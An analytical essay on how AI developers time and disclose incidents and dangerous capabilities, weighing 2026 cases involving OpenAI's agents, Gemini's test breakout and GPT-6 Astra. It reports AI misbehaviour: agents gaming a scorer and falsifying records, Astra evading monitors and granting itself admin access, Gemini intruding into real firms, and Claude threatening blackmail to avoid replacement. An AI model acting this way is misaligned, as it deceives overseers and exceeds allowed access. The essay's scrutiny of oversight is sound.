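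Willison, though a critic of OpenAI's security, argues in its defense that a cover-up makes no sense when the evidence is on dozens of public websites. That is a fair argument against a permanent cover-up. But hardly anyone visited this wiki, and the researchers found it only by searching for sites of its kind, so a company that only wanted to avoid a second scandal during a difficult August had reasonable odds of getting through the month. OpenAI was also releasing a new flagship model, Astra, during the following days.

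TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that investigators later found messages from agents on more than ten other websites, in activity closer to spam than to hacking. It also reports that OpenAI said its review had found nothing as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. Nobody has shown that OpenAI knew about those sites, so the findings are evidence about its monitoring rather than its candour.

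The June visits, the Reuters sources and OpenAI's explanation of why it hadn't published establish fairly well that the company knew about the wiki and withheld that information. Its motive isn't established. The reply to Congress and the insiders' accounts make strategic delay more likely than not, but OpenAI previously had a habit of publishing such incidents as research, so an innocent explanation remains possible.

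### Gemini's three intrusions

In May 2026 the testing firm Irregular ran a hacking exercise in which Google's Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one. The model wasn't supposed to have internet access, but Irregular had left a connection open by mistake. In one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In two others it found and used login details that other companies had exposed online (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

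Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Google confirmed them on Friday, September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. If late July means July 21 to 31, Google had known for 49 to 59 days by then.

Other developers' disclosures provide an unusually good comparison for Google's. Irregular says that it notified all the relevant developers in late July and that the same security problems caused their incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all published disclosures by August 5, so Google probably didn't need until mid-September to investigate a closely related problem.

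Google hasn't claimed that it did. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports Google's explanation that the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model did no damage and withdrew once it identified the companies as real. Google likened this to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that, in Google's view, its safety checks worked as intended.

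The silence was therefore a decision, not the result of slow work. It is still unclear whether Google made that decision because the event was minor or because it wanted to avoid bad headlines.

The bug bounty comparison doesn't help Google much. Companies that run bug bounties have invited people to test them, and there is no sign that these three companies had invited Gemini. The claim that nothing was damaged may well be true, but outsiders can't ask the victims because Google hasn't named them. It hasn't named the model version either. The model's good behaviour also doesn't excuse the open connection, which would have been just as dangerous with a less restrained model.

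Unlike Gemini, which withdrew, Anthropic's model had carried on after realising that it was inside real companies. If Google saw Gemini's withdrawal as a success for its training, early August was an excellent time to say so. Its silence suggests that it expected people to remember the break-ins and forget the withdrawal. The alternative explanation is a general policy of not announcing harmless events, which outsiders can't easily test because applying it leaves no public record.

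Google told the three companies and the federal authorities, which counts in its favour. The dates of those notices aren't public, but Irregular says the affected companies were contacted as part of the investigation, and that it had fixed its own faults weeks before the story appeared. Google therefore seems to have been open with the people who most needed to know. It knowingly kept the matter from everyone else, and its reason for doing so could be true but is rather convenient.

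### Combining the markers

The Gemini case includes a forced disclosure, which is evidence for strategic delay, and a private notice, which is evidence against it. Bayes' rule can combine the two. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability of strategic delay. Suppose also that 80% of strategically delayed incidents come out through forced disclosure, but only 20% of honestly handled ones do, a likelihood ratio of 4. Among forced disclosures, suppose the developer had promptly told the victim in 25% of the strategic cases and 75% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

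| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of strategic delay | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1:4 | 20% |
| Forced disclosure | 4 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Prompt private notice | 1/3 | 1:3 | 25% |

The observer is only slightly more suspicious after both pieces of evidence than at the start, but this result is sensitive to the inputs. If the evidence was on a public website, an honest company would be forced to disclose more often, so a likelihood ratio of 2 might be fairer for the forced disclosure. The probability would then rise to 33% after the forced disclosure and fall to 14% after the second piece of evidence.

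The absence of a marker also counts as evidence. With the same figures, an unprompted disclosure has a 20% likelihood under strategic delay and 80% under honest handling, so it lowers the probability of strategic delay from 20% to about 6%. An observer who records markers only when they look bad will be biased towards suspicion in every case.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each one is conditional on the evidence already counted. Suppose that, before considering other evidence, a company is three times as likely to omit an incident from a related statement if the delay is strategic. If the probability of strategic delay is 50% after a forced disclosure, multiplying the odds by 3 would raise it to 75%. But a company that has said nothing about an incident has nearly always left it out of some related statement. If 95% of strategic cases with a forced disclosure include such an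 omission, and 85% of honest ones do, the correct ratio is about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 53%.

The length of the silence and forced disclosure also overlap as evidence, because a longer silence gives outsiders more time to find the incident. In the earlier calculation for day 60, exposure by an outsider added no evidence beyond the silence itself. News reports can overlap too. Fortune, The Next Web, Outlook Business and The Business Times all reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki, but all four took it from Reuters, so they count as one report.

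Observers can also easily find markers of strategic delay once they suspect a company. Suppose an observer has a list of eight markers, and each appears by chance in a quarter of honest cases, independently of the others. An honest company then has a 90% chance of showing at least one and a 63% chance of showing at least two. Someone who makes up the list while reading about the case can find even more, because they can always add another launch or meeting.

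The safeguard is to write the list first and apply it to companies that nobody suspects as well as to the one in the news. The congressional letter comes close to this. Its signatories sent OpenAI their questions on August 10, and on September 2, two days before the wiki became public, Casar complained that the company hadn't answered them. The signatories couldn't have picked those questions to fit the story, whereas critics pointed to the Astra launch only after they knew what OpenAI had withheld.

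## Delays in reporting dangerous capabilities

A developer may discover a dangerous capability without any event occurring or anyone being harmed, whereas an incident happens on a particular day and usually gives someone reason to complain. If tests show that a model could break into well-protected computers, the developer has no victim to notify, and outside researchers can't find the result by searching the web. The public will learn of it only when the developer chooses, unless an employee or outside tester discloses it.

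The date of a finding also depends on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra, the company's flagship model, had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. A company that stopped testing after a day would have recorded a failure and could truthfully have said it had nothing to report. Light testing can therefore postpone a finding indefinitely. As with unread logs, whether that signals concealment depends on why the company didn't look.

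Publication can also help people misuse a model. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke and the details of the attacks, because some systems might still be vulnerable. As with incidents, this risk is a better reason to withhold the method than the result. People who learn that a model can break into browsers don't learn how to do it themselves, although the model may become more attractive to thieves.

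Observers can usually assume that a developer wants less attention paid to an embarrassing incident, but a developer's interests conflict when its model has a dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, citing national security. Other developers therefore have reason to play down what their models can do, but the same abilities help sell the models. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September, it boasted that the model had found a flaw in hospital software that other leading models had missed, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

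### Six dates to look for

The dates to look for are the first internal result, the confirmed result, the start of internal use, the report to government, the release, and the publication of the system card, the developer's account of a model's tests and risks.

The nearest equivalent of a detection date is the day an internal test first suggested that the model might cross one of the company's danger thresholds. Confirmation comes once staff have repeated the tests, looked for errors and agreed on what the results mean. The company largely controls when it confirms a result, just as it largely controls when it decides that an incident is reportable, so an observer also needs the date of the first result.

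Internal use can begin long before release. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that thousands of Google's employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. A dangerous capability matters as soon as internal use begins, because the model may be working on the company's own systems and a thief could copy it. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that Astra models must pass before staff can use them, followed by a period of restricted use.

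A report to government is the closest thing to private notification. It lets officials run their own tests or prepare defences before the public learns of the capability. Its date is also the hardest to find, since neither the developer nor the government has to announce it.

### OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the tests to "the past few days" and the company's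 conclusion to the night before.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to work with government agencies on testing the model. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 3 it released Astra to a limited set of organisations and published the system card.

If OpenAI's dates are right, it published its provisional conclusion within about a day, 25 days before confirming it and 27 days before the release. The timeline still has gaps. Staff must have been working with Astra by August 7, because OpenAI paused some of that work, but it hasn't published a start date. Its announcements also don't give the day it first told a government agency. Only OpenAI can say whether an earlier test had already shown signs of the result.

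The August statement was less certain than the September one, but it reveals more about OpenAI's willingness to disclose. OpenAI made it before knowing the results of the remaining tests, and so took a real risk of having to retract an alarming claim. Astra later scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI acknowledges that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one that it remembered. OpenAI had to build a new test from 20 recently published flaws.

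Outside testing also left room for disagreement. In tests by Irregular, the firm that ran the Gemini exercise, Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. OpenAI's own experts, however, had seen Astra break a hardened browser and operating system. A cautious company with only Irregular's results might have kept the provisional wording longer.

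An early statement also shows that the company knew of the finding by that date. If OpenAI had waited until September, it could have described the finding as new, and outsiders would have had no easy way to tell that the first worrying results were nearly four weeks old. The early notice gave governments and network defenders that time to prepare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 20% probability that a developer wants its finding to come out late. Suppose also that 60% of developers without that aim publish a warning as soon as they can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but only 10% of those with it do. An early warning then lowers the probability that the developer wants a delay from 20% to 4%. If the developer had such a result weeks before release but first mentioned it on release day, the probability instead rises to 36%. The late statement's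 greater certainty doesn't lower that figure, because either kind of developer may have finished its tests by then.

A company could say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability in every new model without ever settling the matter. OpenAI's August statement deserves more weight because the company changed its work immediately and gave a definite answer 25 days later.

### System cards published after release

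Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson said that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The company published a six-page card on April 16, about three weeks after the release, and a longer report in late June.

Google explained the delay by saying that the model was still a preview. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available. The spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before releasing it. If so, testing doesn't explain the three-week delay. Google may have spent that time writing and checking the card, or may have treated the card as less urgent than the launch. Neither would show that it was hiding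 a particular result. But the public could already use the model, so its preview status was a poor reason to withhold its safety results.

Google had also agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish safety evaluations for major new models, and it made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both pledges exempted information that would increase risk, and the Seoul pledge also exempted information that would reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit. Those exceptions could justify a shorter card, but they don't explain why a card that was safe to publish on April 16 wasn't published sooner.

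In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

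Other developers had similar lapses that year. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a card, according to Fortune (2025).

None of these companies' main 2026 models is a clear repeat of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. OpenAI published Astra's card on time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, but that date alone doesn't show whether xAI published it with the model. Google had already published a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it released the model.

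Argon's case is less clear. Google began giving the model to selected cyber defenders on September 30. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, dates Argon's to October 13. A 217-page safety report also came out in October. The card may have first appeared before October 13, because the list shows only the date of each card's latest update. For example, it gives June 27, 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card appeared in April. By the lawmakers' definition, Argon's card was late only if the public gained access to the model before the card appeared. If release means the first use by outsiders, the card may have been up to 13 days late.

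Google said it was expanding access gradually to improve the safeguards with feedback from early testers. That is a sensible reason to wait before describing the final safeguards, but it doesn't explain a delay in publishing the capability results, at least some of which Google must have had when it decided to restrict access. On September 30, Google did say in general terms that it was restricting access because of Argon's advanced cyber abilities. In the later documents, it added that it couldn't rule out that Argon had reached several danger thresholds, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*.

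| Date | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal result | Days before August 7, 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| Confirmed result | By September 1 | Tests done before release | Not public |
| Start of internal use | By August 7 | Not public | By September 30, 2026 |
| Report to government | Not public | Not public | Voluntary access under way by September 30 |
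| Release | September 3, limited at first | Late March 2025, as a preview | September 30, to selected defenders |
| System card | September 3 | April 16 | By October 13 |

A system card published on time can still change later. By the end of September, OpenAI had clarified Astra's alignment results, removed a comparison chart and corrected some health scores, and it had recorded these changes in a dated log. An observer needs the first version to see what a company disclosed at release.

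### What the law requires at release

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Large developers must also use the report to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but should describe what kind of information they removed and why.

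Publishing a card like Astra's on release day is weaker evidence of candour than it would have been in 2025, because a company in OpenAI's position now has to publish at least a summary. This part of the law did not require the August 7 announcement.

The law counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, but not when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Early access to Argon could arguably fit either description, because users were defending real systems with it but also giving Google feedback on its safeguards. Anyone accusing Google of missing a legal deadline would first need to settle this question and find the card's first publication date.

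The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, but not one of its dangerous abilities. Even some of the training summaries are missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol might not need its own if it is built on Luna. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time it goes on the market. They publish a summary of that report only if this is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

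The largest gap in public reporting is for models used only inside the company. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a report until they deploy a model, so a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months without telling the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European duties mostly apply to models on the market. Public silence about an internal model is therefore normal, and is little evidence of whether the company has found a dangerous capability.

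### Promotion disguised as candour

Observers who distrust silence can also err by treating every alarming announcement as candour. A company that warns that its model may be too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power. The August warning had given Astra almost four weeks of publicity by the time OpenAI launched it. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company used those opening words for the launch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

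The sacrifices a developer makes alongside an announcement help to separate the two motives. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to its strongest cyber abilities, which an advertisement wouldn't normally require. But OpenAI links its two-week pause in some training to the Hugging Face attack, so some of the delay would probably have happened without the capability finding. Outsiders also can't easily check how much work stopped.

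Disclosing unflattering results is better evidence of candour than disclosing a capability that may impress customers, such as breaking into a browser. Astra's system card reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Few customers will want a model that its own developer has trouble monitoring.

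Anthropic had a similar experience in May 2025, when it published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. In one fictional scenario, the model often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a backlash from people who said such results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. Warnings about a model's tendencies are therefore less likely to be promotion than warnings about its capabilities.

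Axios cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings, while another investor called them credible. This is slight evidence against the idea that the warnings are only a sales pitch, though an investor could like hearing that a model is powerful and still dislike talk of disaster.

OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra in about a day, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI then had a written threshold for dangerous capabilities but no published procedure for misalignment. Even so, its promptness about Astra is poor evidence of how it handles news that makes it look careless.

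Google's announcement of Argon raises a similar concern on a smaller scale. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it on September 30 as a model for cyber defence, among other uses. Google's main safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on October 13, so readers heard about the benefits of Argon's hacking skill almost two weeks before they could read Google's fuller account of the dangers.

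A company that announces a capability for publicity hasn't concealed it, and the announcement can still be accurate. Outside tests can help show whether the company exaggerated. Irregular's results for Astra were less dramatic than OpenAI's, but the model still solved about two and a half times as many problems as its predecessor, so the warning had substance even if it was also good publicity.

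## Testing a late report and deciding how to respond

When a late report finally appears, readers can learn as much about the developer's motives from its contents as from its date. Four questions help, and the early ones are the quickest to answer:

1. Does the developer give the detection date, the cause, the scope, the affected parties and what it still doesn't know?
2. Can anyone outside the company verify any of this?
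3. Does the developer admit anything damaging that wasn't already public?
4. Did later evidence confirm the account?

### What reports usually leave out

Most reports do badly on the first question. IT Brew reports that of the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger, only 24% (about 14) came with a fully disclosed root cause, and only 12% (about 7) with the exact model and version. Manifold also found that 92% of the "core details" about how the agents were set up, such as their instructions and reasoning settings, were missing or incomplete.

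An omission this common is weak evidence against any one company. Suppose that 20% of the reports in the ledger came from developers that deliberately delayed, and, as a worst case, that none of those reports fully explained the cause. Since 76% of all reports lack a full explanation, 70% of the other reports must lack one too. A missing explanation would then raise the probability of deliberate delay only from 20% to 26%. By the same calculation, a missing model version would raise it to 23%.

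A missing detection date deserves more suspicion than a missing cause or model description. A developer nearly always knows roughly when its staff discovered the incident, and publishing that date reveals nothing useful to rivals or hackers. But it may not know why its agent misbehaved, and it may have commercial reasons not to describe an unreleased model.

OpenAI's first notice about the Hugging Face attack had several gaps. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) lists questions that the security company Penligent considered unanswered on July 24, including how the models got out, why they chose Hugging Face and what they accessed. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't say when it would come out. These gaps are unsurprising in a notice published about a day after detection, but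 they would be much harder to excuse in a report written two months later.

Vague numbers are also worth looking for. In the first batch of cases under its September framework, OpenAI said that a model had left itself notes 27 times about ignoring its normal constraints. For notes about deceiving the human overseer, it said only "many" times, and it gave no frequency for invented citations, according to Forlini. OpenAI may not have counted, but readers can't tell how serious the second and third cases are.

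A list of unknowns is useful even though it contains no findings. A developer that writes "we have not yet checked whether the agent copied any files" tells readers what to follow up on, and it can't later imply that it had ruled the problem out at the time.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

A costly signal is an action that would hurt a company with something to hide more, or benefit it less, than an honest one. Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check, so a company can make it whether or not it is true. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. A developer that warns a victim to change passwords probably means it, since neither of them wants further damage. When the same developer tells the public that it acted promptly, its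 interests differ from the public's, and the claim needs better support.

| Feature of a late report | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dates that a victim or regulator can compare with its own records | Costly | A false date could expose the company |
| Damaging facts that no outsider had found | Costly | A company trying to limit the reaction would omit them |
| Original logs or transcripts | Costly | Readers may find something the company hoped to hide |
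| A review that the company can't edit | Costly | The company can't control the findings |
| Damaging facts that were already public | Mostly cheap | Repeating them does little extra harm |
| General warnings about a type of risk | Mostly cheap | They give journalists no victim or date to pursue |
| Apologies, and promises without a date | Cheap | Any company can make them |

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack contained some damaging admissions. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its own training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. It also disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra had given itself administrator access during a test. OpenAI released Astra eight days later, so a company concerned only with its launch would have had good reason to leave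 that out.

Other admissions in the report were less damaging to OpenAI than they seem. OpenAI wrote that models had begun finding ways to communicate and reach the internet during training in May and June, but it had already described much of this at the Black Hat conference. METR also published its own findings on the same day as OpenAI, so some of the bad news would have become public without OpenAI's report.

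Disclosing a risk in general terms can also distract readers from the omission of a specific incident. The Next Web argues that OpenAI published categories of risk, such as Astra's occasional evasion of oversight, but withheld actual instances of the same behaviour. Customers who read that a model "sometimes evades monitoring" learn something important, but not that this had already happened on somebody's website.

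The last question, whether later evidence confirmed the account, may take months to answer. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies acknowledged their incidents had gone further than they first said. Such a correction doesn't prove the first account was dishonest, because companies that keep investigating will keep finding things. If the company found the new facts and published them unprompted, the correction counts slightly in its favour. If outsiders found them, the observer should check whether the company already had them when it wrote the first account.

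### The METR and Redwood review

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between July 29 and August 16. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

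OpenAI gave the reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning. The reviewers also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Some agents also researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The report included these unflattering findings even though OpenAI had the right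 to remove non-public information from it.

The reviewers also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough data by searching the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. From the matches, they estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity. Their first set had been much smaller, about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out that this data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196, a request that a company seeking only a superficial endorsement could have refused.

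The review also had substantial limits. It covered June 26 to July 13, a period OpenAI set, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions to examine, one of which OpenAI suggested. The questions didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had developed, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The reviewers couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to research.

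Critics thought these terms ruled out real independence. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the review was like investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected that METR's access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. He wanted dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they needed. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied the reviewers anything they requested, and called for mandatory audits.

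Wildeford is right that the reviewers had little time. Even if all three had worked on all six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents. The wreckage comparison is less exact, because although OpenAI had made the main model unavailable for new experiments, the reviewers could still read the record of what it had done.

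METR acknowledges most of these problems. The AI agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the reviewers found that the model often sided with the agents it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The reviewers also partly concede Krueger's point. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

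OpenAI's power to redact weakens the review's credibility as a signal more than any other feature, since a company risks less when it can remove the worst findings. As a partial safeguard, the agreement let the reviewers describe its general terms freely and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. They stated that it hadn't. OpenAI did limit them to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained, citing intellectual property.

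The review is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but much weaker evidence about delay, because its scope did not cover when OpenAI's staff learned of each incident or what they did next. It does contain two useful details. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had copied the message board on July 20, and the latest entries in the copy date from July 19, which fits the detection date OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face attack. According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers had also known since at least May that the models were making improvised message boards. The footnote appeared nine days before the public learned of the German wiki, and it was not needed to answer the seven questions. Talking to staff can therefore turn up evidence outside a review's formal scope.

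### Evidence gathered without permission

Researchers who work from public websites don't need a developer's invitation, so the developer can't limit their questions, edit their findings or choose when they publish. The Nightingale researchers, who found the German wiki, also released their data. Willison turned it into a searchable database that anyone can download, so readers can check the researchers' claims in a way they can't check METR's.

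Publishing the data also helped others find more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours of the first news report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By September 10, his volunteer group, Swarmchasers, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

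Most of those finds were small, however, and many lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually couldn't tell whose agents they were. This is the main weakness of public evidence, and it matters for judging a delay because a company can't have withheld an incident that wasn't its own.

Transluce examined thousands of requests that agents had sent through urlquery.net, a public web security service, and found activity going back to March 6, 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Transluce thought two of the incidents might involve a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own.

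A later report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Besides the attempt on Canada's national archives, the researchers found one against a US Department of Education site. Both attempts were crude and failed. Agents had also aggressively probed many other US government sites. The researchers found no case in this data of an agent obtaining non-public information, and they said so near the start of the report. They volunteered a fact that makes their discovery less dramatic, which is a reason to trust the rest of the report.

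Public records can also reveal incidents involving developers that have disclosed little. An October 14 entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes agents running on Grok 4.5 and on models from the MiniMax and GLM families. The agents tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark tests. Anyone can run a public benchmark, so the models' developers may not have known about this. Another entry from the same day lists both the model and the operator as unknown.

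Outsiders' evidence is best for establishing that something happened and when, but it rarely shows when the developer found out. The German wiki was a lucky exception because someone on OpenAI's network had visited the site. METR had private records and access to staff but little freedom to choose its subject, so its strengths were almost the opposite. When invited and uninvited researchers agree on a fact, an observer can be fairly confident of it.

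### What staff can report, and to whom

Employees are often the only people who can say when a company knew about an incident and why it stayed quiet. For example, Blumenthal cites an OpenAI employee, quoted in Time magazine, who said of the Hugging Face attack that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, lets staff report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, and prohibits retaliation against those who do so in good faith. The authorities include regulators, police, Congress and a hotline run by California's attorney general. But it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. In the European Union, staff who go public may have legal protection in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act or when they reasonably believe that someone may conceal or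 destroy evidence.

Companies have legitimate secrets, so rules against leaks are normal, but they mean that the best evidence about a delay tends to reach the public anonymously or not at all. Newspaper readers then have to rely on a reporter's judgement of an unnamed employee, whereas a regulator can question a named one and ask for documents.

OpenAI's internal route is also limited. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this isn't a formal investigation. If senior managers had carefully considered an incident and decided not to publish it, the process could end there, even though the employee was complaining about that decision. An employee who believed that not publishing the incident broke the law could report it as misconduct, which does lead to an investigation.

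### When a late developer will speak

Suppose a developer has already sat on an incident for two months and is wondering whether to report it. Reporting will cost it something in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Call that cost L. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that someone exposes the incident, at a larger cost C. A developer that cares only about these costs will report if

L < q × C

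Suppose a developer that stays silent has a 40% chance of being exposed and would lose 100 if it were. Its expected loss from silence is 40, so it reports if it would lose 30 by reporting and stays silent if it would lose 50.

| Chance of exposure (q) | Expected cost of silence | If reporting costs 30 | If reporting costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 40% | 40 | Reports | Stays silent |
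| 60% | 60 | Reports | Reports |

The public partly determines all three numbers. Volunteers who search the web for stray agents raise q, and stiff penalties for concealment raise C. L depends partly on how critics, customers and courts treat a company that comes forward. If they treat a voluntary report as harshly as a concealed incident that is later exposed, L equals C, and a self-interested developer will report only when exposure is certain.

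The chance of exposure also depends on the kind of incident. A dangerous capability that staff discover in a private test may have only a 5% chance of being exposed, so if the penalty for concealment is 100, the expected penalty for silence is 5. Even a mild reaction to a voluntary report would then keep the company quiet, so lenient treatment can't do much to encourage disclosure unless someone inside the company can report the finding or an outsider can inspect the tests.

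Real companies are more complicated than the formula. Some staff will want to report because they think it is right, and managers may misjudge the odds. A developer that followed the formula strictly might not have sent OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, because outsiders might never have discovered the breach.

### Leniency for late reports

The formula supports treating voluntary late reports gently. Once a developer is late, the delay can't be undone, but a report can still help victims who may have an open security hole and other developers who may be about to repeat the mistake. A lower L encourages such reports, which also give observers a better idea of how often companies conceal incidents.

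The obvious objection is that a company that expects gentle treatment later has less reason to report now. Suppose that reporting an incident today would cost a developer 10, and that waiting a month would let a product launch go ahead undisturbed, which is worth 15. There is a 10% chance that someone exposes the incident during the month, at a cost of 100. If a late report also costs 10, the expected cost of waiting is

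0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (10 − 15) = 5.5

The expected loss from waiting is less than the loss of 10 from reporting today, so the developer waits. If the loss from a late report is 30 instead, the expected loss from waiting rises to 23.5 and the developer reports today.

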